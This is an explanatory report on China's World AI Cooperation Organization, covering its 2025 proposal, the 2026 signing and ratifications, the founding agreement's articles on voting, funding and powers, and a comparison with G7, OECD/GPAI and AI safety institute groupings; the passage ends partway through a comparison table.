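# China's World AI Cooperation Organization as an alternative to Western-led AI groups

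## How the organization was proposed and founded

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Shanghai-based intergovernmental organization for artificial intelligence. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025 at the similarly named World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, eight more followed at the end of that month, and in November the Chinese government put the total at 38. WAICO's official aims are to promote international cooperation on AI and to help govern the technology worldwide. Chinese leaders present it above all as a service to developing countries.

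Governments already discussed AI in other groups before WAICO existed. The United States and its allies founded and lead the best known of these, and most developing countries do not belong to them. WAICO might become a place where states deal with the dangers of the most capable AI systems, including those that Chinese companies build. Or it might mainly compete with the older groups for members and influence, and do little about those dangers. It is too early to tell, because as of December 2026 WAICO is a signed agreement with little visible organization behind it.

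### Terms and existing groups

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Frontier risk is the danger that such systems will cause large-scale harm. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, through an accident, or through a loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI.

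Many governments have a more immediate worry that their countries will get little out of AI. The usual remedy is called capacity-building, which means giving states the skills, computing power, models, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most of the states that ask for it belong to the Global South, a loose political grouping of the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. They often complain that existing arrangements are clubs, meaning that they admit only states that meet some test, such as shared values, technical capability or an invitation from existing members.

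Three Western-led groups matter most for the comparison with WAICO.

- The G7 Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union also taking part). In October of that year the G7 leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI.
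- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019 that a number of non-members have also endorsed. In 2024 it joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group that Canada and France had taken the lead in creating, and the two now work as one partnership.
- The international network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test advanced models and study how to measure their dangers. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya among its members.

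None of these groups can compel a company to do anything, so the bar WAICO has to clear is lower than it may look.

### From principles to a proposal

China's diplomacy on AI governance goes back to October 2023, when President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of states that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In this short statement of principles, China called for AI to remain under human control, for testing and assessment based on a system's level of risk, and for a larger voice for developing countries. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China that week.

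Sovereignty was already part of the message. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) traces the principle from the Initiative, which said that suppliers of AI abroad should "respect other countries’ national sovereignty", to a position paper that China took to the United Nations in July 2026. The position paper states it more broadly, saying that states should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and that each has the right to choose its own path of technological development. This appeals to governments that fear dependence on foreign technology. But it could conflict with managing frontier risk, since checking whether a dangerous system is safe may mean letting outsiders examine it.

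In the Initiative, China also supported discussions within the UN framework on an international body to govern AI. However, China drew up the plan for WAICO, invited states to sign, and founded it as an organization independent of the UN. WAICO's agreement still commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, in a speech at the opening of that year's WAIC. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China was already tentatively considering Shanghai as the seat, and ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part in the conference. Li said that global AI governance was fragmented, that countries differed widely in their regulatory ideas and rules, and that they needed a framework with broad support soon. Li also warned that AI could become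 an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and cited chip shortages and barriers to talent exchange as obstacles.

Li's two complaints, fragmented rules and exclusion, call for different remedies. A forum could reduce fragmentation if the main AI powers all took part and agreed on something. But a new organization may even add to it, because governments would have one more venue to attend and one more set of documents to reconcile with the rest. Talks will do little about exclusion unless those who have computing power, models and expertise share them. Li's argument is stronger as a case for including more states than for creating another body.

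China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. Most of its thirteen points concern the development and use of AI: innovation, industrial applications, digital infrastructure, open exchange of technology, data supply, energy use, and public-sector adoption. Others deal with technical standards, the UN's work on digital governance, capacity-building, and the involvement of companies and researchers alongside states. One point covers safety. In it, China proposed assessing risks in a timely way, managing systems by category and level of risk, sharing information about threats, and making arrangements for emergencies.

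That safety point is the part of the plan closest to frontier risk, but it only lists topics. It sets no threshold for when a system counts as dangerous and places no duty on any state or company. The Belarusian newspaper SB News, in *Development under control*, summarizes the plan as a call on all parties to take "concrete and effective actions", and the text is not much more specific than that. The White House had published its own AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, three days before Li spoke.

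In August 2025, ChinaTechNews notes, the UN set up two AI bodies of its own: a panel of independent scientists, and a global dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern the technology. The dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. States therefore already had a new forum open to all of them when WAICO began.

### Xi's appeal at Gyeongju and the white paper

Xi took up Li's proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. APEC's 21 member economies account for about half of world trade. According to Fudan University's summary of the speech, Xi hoped that WAICO would provide the world with "public goods" on AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Economists define a public good as something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Shared safety research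 fits that definition fairly well, but computing power does not, because a chip one country is using is unavailable to another. Someone therefore has to pay for computing power and decide who gets it.

Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit*, a briefing drawn from Reuters reporting, describes Xi's remarks at the summit as his first public comments on the plan, and notes that President Donald Trump had met Xi and then flown home before the summit. The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI internationally. Xi could therefore present China as the power that still believed in multilateral cooperation, with nobody of equal rank there to respond. The same briefing connects the appeal to China's promotion of cheaper AI models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An organization that helps developing countries adopt AI would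 also help Chinese companies find users there. This gives China a commercial reason to fund WAICO even if the organization never does anything about safety, though it does not make the offer insincere.

On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, held a press conference on a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. By then China was "stepping up preparations" for WAICO, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua republished by Fudan University, and was inviting all parties to join. WAICO is part of a wider Chinese campaign, reflected in the paper's title, to change how international institutions distribute influence, and AI is the field in which China can offer the most.

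### The signing

The ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. China's Foreign Ministry reports in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that representatives of 29 countries signed in all, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), ten signatories were African and twelve Asian, and the others included Russia, Brazil and Serbia.

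Xi announced the result at the conference the next day, calling WAICO a major step by China "to answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, ChinaTechNews reports, Xi argued that no single country should monopolize AI and compared its development to a symphony rather than "a solo performance by a single country". Li's 2025 warning had been about a few countries and companies, whereas Xi's was about one country, presumably the United States.

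Wang Yi described WAICO's purpose in more practical terms when he met Guterres on 17 July. He said it would help the Global South keep pace with the spread of AI, strengthen capacity-building and "avert a new intelligence divide", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026). Guterres replied that the UN was ready to support WAICO in playing an important role. At the conference, he had called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

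Guterres's presence gave the founding a legitimacy that China could not have supplied alone, but it did not make WAICO a UN body. The support offered was a promise to communicate and cooperate, without money or a mandate. The argument about a handful of countries also does not favour WAICO in particular, because every state already has a seat in the UN's own dialogue, while most states have not signed the Shanghai agreement.

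Xinhua also describes WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI. This appears to be right if it means a free-standing organization with its own treaty, although governments had been cooperating on AI inside the OECD for years. The official accounts of the founding mention security and ethical challenges and the aim of keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but no dangers specific to frontier systems. The reasons Xi and Wang spelled out were about who takes part and who benefits.

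More countries signed within two weeks, bringing the total to 37. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to China's Foreign Ministry in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

### Where WAICO stands in December 2026

The total has since risen by one. ChinaTechNews, citing the South China Morning Post, gave 38 signatories on 19 August, and China's Foreign Ministry used the same figure in November. Neither named the additional state. If both counts are right, WAICO gained no signatories between August and November, after its first rush. China is still recruiting. At a meeting with his counterparts from the Mekong region on 4 November, Wang Yi said that China would welcome more of their countries into WAICO, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign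 Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026).

Chinese officials call all 38 states "founding members", which blurs the legal distinction between signatories and members. A member is bound by the agreement. To become bound, a signatory usually has to ratify it, which means confirming its consent after any approval its own law requires. Until then, under the general law of treaties, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose, and it can still decide not to join. A treaty of this kind normally enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it.

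China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature, decided to ratify it on 6 November 2026, and Beijing Daily (2026) published the one-sentence decision in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (2026), *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, praised the speed of the decision, which came less than four months after the signing, and repeated the original complaints that AI governance is fragmented and gives developing countries too little say.

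Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin then signed a decree accepting the agreement. The government published the decree on 18 November, and the Russian Foreign Ministry is to notify China (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification where a treaty allows it, and many governments use it because it can avoid a parliamentary vote. There is no record of a third state completing either step, and no announcement that the agreement has entered into force.

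Even less is in place on the practical side. On 9 November, when asked about the ratification, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep working "to promote the physical operation of WAICO", according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). The Chinese version, which Yicai (2026) printed in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, is plainer. It describes the ratification as a sign of China's commitment to the *choujian* process, which means preparing and setting up something that is not yet running.

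This casts doubt on ChinaTechNews's August report that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai. If the secretariat had been working, the ministry would hardly have chosen Guo's words three months later. ChinaTechNews may have meant a preparatory office. No public record has turned up of a head of the secretariat or a first meeting of WAICO's Council, though China may have made appointments without announcing them. The latest firm evidence is the Russian decree of 18 November 2026.

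## What the founding agreement provides

Until WAICO has staff and a record of decisions, its founding agreement is the best evidence of what it could do. The description of individual articles here follows a legal analysis published in August 2026 by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes the same basic structure and adds a few details.

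### Purposes and functions

Article 2 lists four purposes for WAICO. The first is to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all. The second is to expand international cooperation and help create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development. The third is to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technologies and services easier to get. The fourth is to address the risks of AI collectively while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. This fourth purpose covers frontier risk, but also almost anything else that can go wrong with AI, from biased hiring software to fraud.

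The list of functions in Article 3 is more concrete. WAICO is to:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members
- strengthen international cooperation on capacity-building
- align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, promote interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and share good practice
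- strengthen cooperation in AI science and technology, and encourage joint work on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organizations.

Magliveras remarks that WAICO's functions arguably overlap with its purposes, but they overlap very little on safety. Addressing risk is one of the four purposes, yet none of the six functions is specifically about it, and none mentions testing models or investigating accidents. China's 2025 action plan proposed sharing information about threats and making arrangements for emergencies, but neither idea appears in Article 3. The Council could still choose to take up such work as part of governance rules or good practice.

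Early signs suggest that WAICO will start with other work. SESEC lists three priorities for the organization: capacity-building, the matching platform and support for the UN. Guo Jiakun spoke of practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South when he described its future work on 9 November, Xinhua reported.

The matching platform is the most unusual item on the list. Presumably a government that wanted, say, cloud computing or a model for spotting crop disease would post a request, and companies or institutes in other member states would offer to meet it. Most of the offers would probably be Chinese, because China has by far the largest AI industry among the signatories. The platform would be useful to a health ministry with no AI supplier of its own, but it would also make WAICO something of a sales channel, an awkward role for a body also meant to promote safe AI.

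Aligning rules and standards may be the more important function in the long run. A technical standard can fix how developers test a system, which data formats they use or how they describe a model's limits. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an intergovernmental body of mostly former Soviet states, summarizes this function as "harmonizing technical standards". This is stronger than Magliveras's "align and coordinate", because harmonizing usually means making rules the same, while states can coordinate rules that stay different. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Countries could adopt Chinese-led standards without a vote, because a country that takes Chinese equipment, models and training will often find it cheapest to use the standards that come with them.

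Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and military targeting systems. This probably made signing easier for states with large armed forces. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military systems. The limit is harder to apply to general-purpose models, since a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. Magliveras gives no definition of "civilian" from the agreement. If a government refused to discuss a model because its army used it, the Council would have to decide for itself whether that use made the model military.

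### The Council and the Secretariat

Article 5 gives WAICO only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The voting rules imply that every member has a seat on the Council. The agreement doesn't create a scientific panel or an inspectorate, but the Council may set up subsidiary bodies as it sees fit, so it could create a safety committee without amending the agreement.

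SESEC says the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization. The United States or the European Union could then follow the work without joining. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies, which build nearly all frontier AI.

Under Article 6, the Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Such wording usually leads to some rotation among regions, but it does not guarantee rotation or rule out a Chinese chair. Magliveras found no further details on the chair's authority or duties and presumes that the Council will settle them in its rules of procedure.

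Those rules could be as important as the agreement's articles, and another new organization in China gives an idea of how states might write them. The International Mangrove Center, an intergovernmental body for protecting coastal forests, held its first council meeting in Shenzhen on 26 July 2026. The agenda included rules of procedure with 52 articles, which the center's interim secretariat had drafted and sent out for comment in January, late April and July. It consulted signatories as well as members, so states could comment before ratifying. Only seven countries did, sending 25 comments in all on matters such as the quorum, who may represent a state, deadlines for documents and working languages. The secretariat accepted most of the suggestions but declined to add French and Spanish as working languages because it lacked the budget.

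If WAICO follows the same course, officials in Shanghai will write the first draft and most signatories will say little about it. A decision about translation costs, for example, could determine how well delegates follow a debate on technical standards, because many signatories use French, Spanish or Portuguese in government. A state that wants to limit China's influence over WAICO should probably take part in the drafting, where a few careful comments can change the text.

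### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, the Council makes decisions at plenary sessions, which require a quorum of two-thirds of all member states. Members first try to reach consensus, which in most international bodies means that nobody present formally objects. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a draft decision passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

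Under *Article IX Decision-Making*, the World Trade Organization similarly votes only when its members cannot reach consensus. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast is normally enough, which is a lower threshold than WAICO's. Magliveras does not quote a clause giving each WAICO member one vote, but he counts votes that way and mentions no weighting. Equal votes are also usual in international organizations other than financial bodies such as the World Bank, where states that contribute more money have more votes.

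The table applies the rule to several possible sizes of WAICO, with one vote per state and no abstentions. Every figure has to be rounded up because a state cannot cast a fraction of a vote.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes against that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
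| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gets lower figures in two cases. He writes that if all 29 original signatories became members, any 13 of them could carry a decision, and that with three members a single vote in favour would be enough. He appears to have rounded down. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so 13 votes out of 20 fall just short. With two members present, one vote is only half, so both must agree.

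His figures can still be right if some members abstain. Under the usual meaning of "present and voting", a state that abstains counts towards the quorum but not towards the vote. If one of 20 members abstained, 13 of the remaining 19 votes would pass the decision. If one of two members abstained, the other could pass it alone. Abstentions matter more in a large WAICO than these examples suggest. If 26 of 38 members attended and 14 of them abstained because the subject was remote from their concerns, eight of the remaining 12 votes would decide for the whole organization. Many small states have no AI specialists in their delegations, so this could easily happen with technical standards.

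The Council will also have to decide what "present" means. *Voting rights in treaties* (2024), a briefing from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, describes how European Union negotiators threatened to walk out of talks on a pandemic agreement if voting was limited to parties "duly accredited and present". The EU wanted to cast votes for absent member states. A regional bloc in WAICO might ask for the same right.

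Magliveras reports no veto for China or any other member. If WAICO has at least four members and none abstains, no single state can vote down a decision. China would need nine allies to block one at a full session of 29 members and twelve at a full session of 37 or 38. Other groups could also block decisions without China. SESEC counts 13 African states among the first 37 signatories, and if all 13 ratified and voted together, they could block any proposal at a full session, including one from China. According to the text printed in Beijing Daily, China's legislature accepted these terms without stating any reservation.

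This legally limits China's power over WAICO, though the Council may rarely test the limit. WTO members have hardly ever voted on a contested matter, because outvoting a major trading power would achieve little if that power then refused to cooperate. WAICO's members would have even more reason to avoid outvoting China if they depended on it for most of what the organization offers. Someone must also decide when "every effort" to reach consensus has failed. If the chair decides, a cautious one could keep a proposal that China disliked in discussion for years.

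### Who pays

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions to WAICO. The article also lets WAICO accept money from governments, which Magliveras takes to mean non-member governments, and from international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which presumably means that it can charge for services.

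The Council is to agree on a scale for annual contributions, based on the one that members already use in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council could also consider a member's level of economic development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. One likely reason is that nearly every state already has a UPU contribution class, which spares WAICO a long negotiation over a new scale.

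The choice also affects how much China pays. In the postal system, each class stands for a number of units. The largest contributors have traditionally paid 50 units, states in the lowest ordinary class one, and the least developed countries half a unit. If WAICO had 37 members and China paid 50 units, China would cover about 22% of contributions if the other 36 averaged five units, and about 58% if they averaged one. The UN's scale, which mainly follows national income, would put China's share much higher. China pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, which is roughly three-quarters of what all of WAICO's known signatories pay together.

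Compared with an income-based scale, the postal scale probably makes WAICO look less like a Chinese-funded body, but it also keeps the budget small. If a least developed country paid 10,000 dollars a year, China would pay one million dollars for its 50 units, and all members together would contribute between 1.7 and 4.6 million dollars in the two examples above. That would pay for a modest office and some meetings, but not for the computing power that many signatories want. The Council could raise the price of a unit, but this would raise the poorest members' bills in proportion.

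Anything ambitious will therefore need outside money, or a Chinese contribution well above the scale. Article 9 requires the Council to approve donations and bars any that would prejudice, restrict, distort or alter WAICO's purposes or functions. If members cannot agree on a donation, the two-thirds rule applies, so China could not approve one alone.

The conditions would stop a crude attempt to buy a decision. They do less to stop donors from gaining influence in the usual way, by paying for the projects they like and leaving the rest unfunded. The World Health Organization has had this problem for decades, because most of its money comes from voluntary contributions and donors have earmarked much of it for particular programmes. A Chinese cloud company could offer WAICO free computing for a training scheme in Africa, which would be fully consistent with the organization's purposes. Over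 time, such gifts could still determine which of the six functions got any attention. Magliveras mentions no cap on what a single donor may give and no duty to publish donations, though the Council could add both when it adopts its financial regulations.

Magliveras suggests that, under the provision on project revenue, WAICO could sell services to members, non-members, groups of states or other international organizations. If it came to depend on this income, its staff would have a reason to keep projects going, which would conflict with any future role in warning members that a system was unsafe.

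China also has advantages that do not depend on its share of the budget. As host, it will probably provide the building, and it will control the visas of everyone who comes to work or meet there. It also appears to keep the treaty's official records, since Sputnik reported that Russia is to notify China of its acceptance. For many large treaties, governments notify the UN Secretary-General instead. The role is clerical and carries no vote, but it means Chinese officials are the first to know who has joined. These advantages are likely to give China more say over WAICO's daily work than over its formal decisions.

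### Joining, starting and leaving

Under Article 10, any state may become a member. Magliveras found no criteria or requirements, only a rule that the Council approves applications. The written terms are very open, but approval follows the same voting rule as other decisions, so a little over a third of the members voting could block an applicant without having to show that it had failed any test. The original signatories can join by ratifying the agreement, without this approval.

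Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China and Russia have already completed their procedures, so one more state would be enough. Magliveras thinks the drafters chose such a low number to make sure that work could begin early. He also warns that if few other states followed, WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of founding an international organization and put its future in doubt.

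By the arithmetic above, one state could not normally decide alone, so the worst case is a little less extreme than Magliveras's. But a small first Council would still have a great deal of power, because it would adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and approve the first donations. With three members, any two could do all of this over the third's objection. China and one partner could therefore write the rules for everyone who joined later, although the other two members could also outvote China. Once WAICO had 38 members, changing what those first states had decided would take 26 votes at a full session, assuming the Council amends its rules the same way it takes other decisions.

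China has good reasons not to use this opportunity. It wants dozens of states to ratify, and rules that two or three others had passed without them would put off governments still hesitating. Consulting all the signatories first, as the mangrove center did, would take little effort, but nothing Magliveras describes would require the first members to wait.

Under Article 17, a member can leave WAICO simply by giving written notice and naming a date at least one year ahead. It remains responsible for obligations that arose before that date, including unpaid contributions. The clause is fairly standard. It protects small states that fear being drawn into something they cannot control, but a large contributor could also leave the budget short at a year's notice.

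### What the Council can and cannot require

The governance powers that the agreement clearly gives WAICO all depend on persuasion. Members can compare their AI strategies, draft common rules, recommend standards and try to build consensus. Magliveras describes no power to inspect a company or data centre, no duty on governments to report dangerous models or accidents, and no penalty for a state that ignores a Council decision. He does not even mention the loss of voting rights for unpaid dues, a common sanction in international organizations. SESEC's summary contains none of these things either. Magliveras does not discuss every article, so one that he passes over could contain a modest reporting duty. But he is a lawyer assessing WAICO's importance as a regulator, so he is very unlikely to have left out a power of inspection.

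Despite this, Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could make hard law (rules that states are legally obliged to follow) in the form of "legally binding principles and guidelines", with "no need for a treaty". If he is right, two-thirds of the members voting could impose AI rules on the rest, which would make WAICO much more powerful than its list of functions suggests.

This idea has some merit. The Council is WAICO's decision-making body, and Magliveras reports no clause limiting its decisions to recommendations. International organizations can also have unwritten powers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found that the UN had the powers it needed to perform its duties, even where the Charter did not mention them. A supporter of a strong WAICO could argue that one of its purposes is to address AI's risks collectively, and that voluntary guidelines will not achieve this.

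The argument against is stronger. In a 1996 case about the World Health Organization (WHO), the same court held that an international organization has only the powers its members have given it for its particular functions. WAICO's functions are to align, coordinate, promote, encourage and share, all of which it can do without binding anyone. States that want to be bound by a vote normally put that in writing. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt regulations on a few listed subjects, such as quarantine, which then bind every member that does not opt out in time. Magliveras points to no comparable clause in the WAICO agreement. Such a clause would also be surprising, since SESEC describes respect for national sovereignty as one of WAICO's principles.

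Some Council decisions will bind members, but these concern WAICO itself. For example, members must pay the contribution that the Council sets and follow the rules of procedure at meetings. Such obligations are common to almost all organizations, and are much more limited than rules on which AI models a government may allow on its territory. A government that objected could leave after giving a year's notice.

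WAICO could still contribute to binding rules by slower routes. The Council could draft a separate treaty, which would bind the states that ratified it. The members could amend the founding agreement to give the Council new powers. Or the Council could adopt a voluntary standard that governments then wrote into their own laws or purchasing rules. The last route is the most realistic because each state would keep control over what it accepted. If the Chinese government made a WAICO safety standard compulsory, model developers in China would have to follow it, but developers in countries outside WAICO could ignore it.

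## Who can join, who has signed and how Western-led groups differ

China presents WAICO as open to every state, unlike groups that choose their members. The written rules mostly support this. But the Western-led groups have admitted more developing countries than one might expect from this comparison, and some of those countries have also signed the WAICO agreement.

### Entry rules

A body has open membership if any state can join by accepting its founding document. Any further test makes it a club.

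WAICO is almost open in this sense. The only barrier is the Council's approval, and organizations that almost everyone regards as universal have similar requirements. A new UN member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where five states hold a veto, and then two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. WAICO would become a club only if its Council started approving applicants selectively. Problems are most likely when an applicant's statehood is disputed. Kosovo, for example, would have to win a vote among states that probably include China, Russia and Serbia, none of which recognizes it.

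The G7 has no application procedure, and a country can join only if the existing members agree to invite it. In May 2024 Japan launched a wider group to support the G7's work on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Supporters*, describes it as a "voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the process. The Friends Group started with 49 countries and regions, according to Newsday, and had 66 by March 2026, according to Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications. By comparison, 38 have signed up to WAICO.

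Nordot (2024) reported that Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, spoke of a framework for like-minded nations. If "like-minded" implies a test of values, the test cannot be strict, because the Friends Group includes Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, where voters have no realistic way of removing the ruling party.

A member of the Friends Group has less influence than a WAICO member would. The G7 finished its principles and code before the Friends Group existed, so a government that joins is supporting a text it did not write. A WAICO member gets a vote on rules that nobody has drafted yet. For a foreign ministry that resents joining institutions shaped by other countries, that vote may matter more than ease of joining.

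Companies can take part in the Hiroshima process through the Partners' Community, which Japan created for them in 2025, whereas WAICO has no known provision for companies as observers. The Japanese ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners, as well as the World Bank.

The OECD admits a country only after a long review of its laws and policies, and every existing member has to agree. Adhering to the OECD's AI principles is much easier, and non-member governments can do so without joining the organization. GPAI's requirements fall between the two. Applicants are expected to support the OECD principles, and existing members decide whether to admit them. GPAI's founders committed in 2020 to AI that respects human rights and their shared democratic values.

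On paper, GPAI therefore has the clearest values test of the Western-led groups, yet its members have just admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The partnership now includes more than 40 countries, according to Scene Now's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either GPAI's members apply the test loosely, or they judge a government by what it intends to do about AI rather than by how it came to power.

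The network of AI safety institutes is the hardest to join. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten launched the network. Because the members cooperate on testing methods, a government needs a public body that can take part in technical work, and the current members have to want it to join. Most WAICO signatories lack such a body, so they would not qualify regardless of their politics.

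### Who has signed

The table lists 37 of the 38 signatories because the name of the other is not public. It follows SESEC in placing Russia in Asia and Georgia in Europe.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
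| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese science-exchange centre that these states have nearly half of the world's territory and population. That estimate is somewhat high, since both shares are around two-fifths according to ordinary land and population figures. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of these states' combined population.

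Support is strongest among China's neighbours. András Hárs, an international lawyer at Hungary's National University of Public Service, points out in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that Turkmenistan is the only Central Asian state not to have signed. Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed. Of the ten states that in 2025 belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping led by China and Russia, all except India have signed.

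Few countries elsewhere have signed. The organization claims to answer the call of the Global South, but only a minority of Global South countries have signed so far. Only three of the Arab League's 22 members have done so (Algeria, Oman and Sudan), and no Pacific island state has. In Latin America, Hárs found that only Brazil and "the traditionally three most left-leaning states", meaning Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, had signed, although Dominica has since signed too. Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile and Peru have not.

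The most surprising case is Africa, where only ten states signed at the ceremony, although China has diplomatic relations with all but one. Hárs takes this as a possible sign of caution towards China. Three more signed two weeks later, bringing the total to about a quarter of African states. Hárs also argues that Ethiopia and Kenya owe China so much for infrastructure that they "had little choice" but to sign. He gives no evidence for this, and debt is a poor predictor of which other countries signed. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and is not among the named signatories.

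### A study of fifteen institutions

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of WAICO with other bodies. The paper, a draft dated June 2026, the month before the signing, uses public documents to code fifteen prominent international instruments and institutions on AI, including WAICO as China had then proposed it.

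They recorded four main things. The entry rule says whether a body is open to all states, regional, or restricted by values or capability. Breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. Formalization runs from 0 to 5, and a body earns a point for having each of five things: voting rules, a budget, a secretariat, a clearly defined membership and a charter that anyone can read. To measure orientation, the authors judged how much each document emphasized seven families of principles, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the seven in a formula:

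orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that sovereignty, development and openness outweigh rights and safety. A separate score, from 0 to 2, measures emphasis on the global AI divide. These are the results for nine of the fifteen cases.

| Instrument or institution | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
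| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| GPAI | Values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
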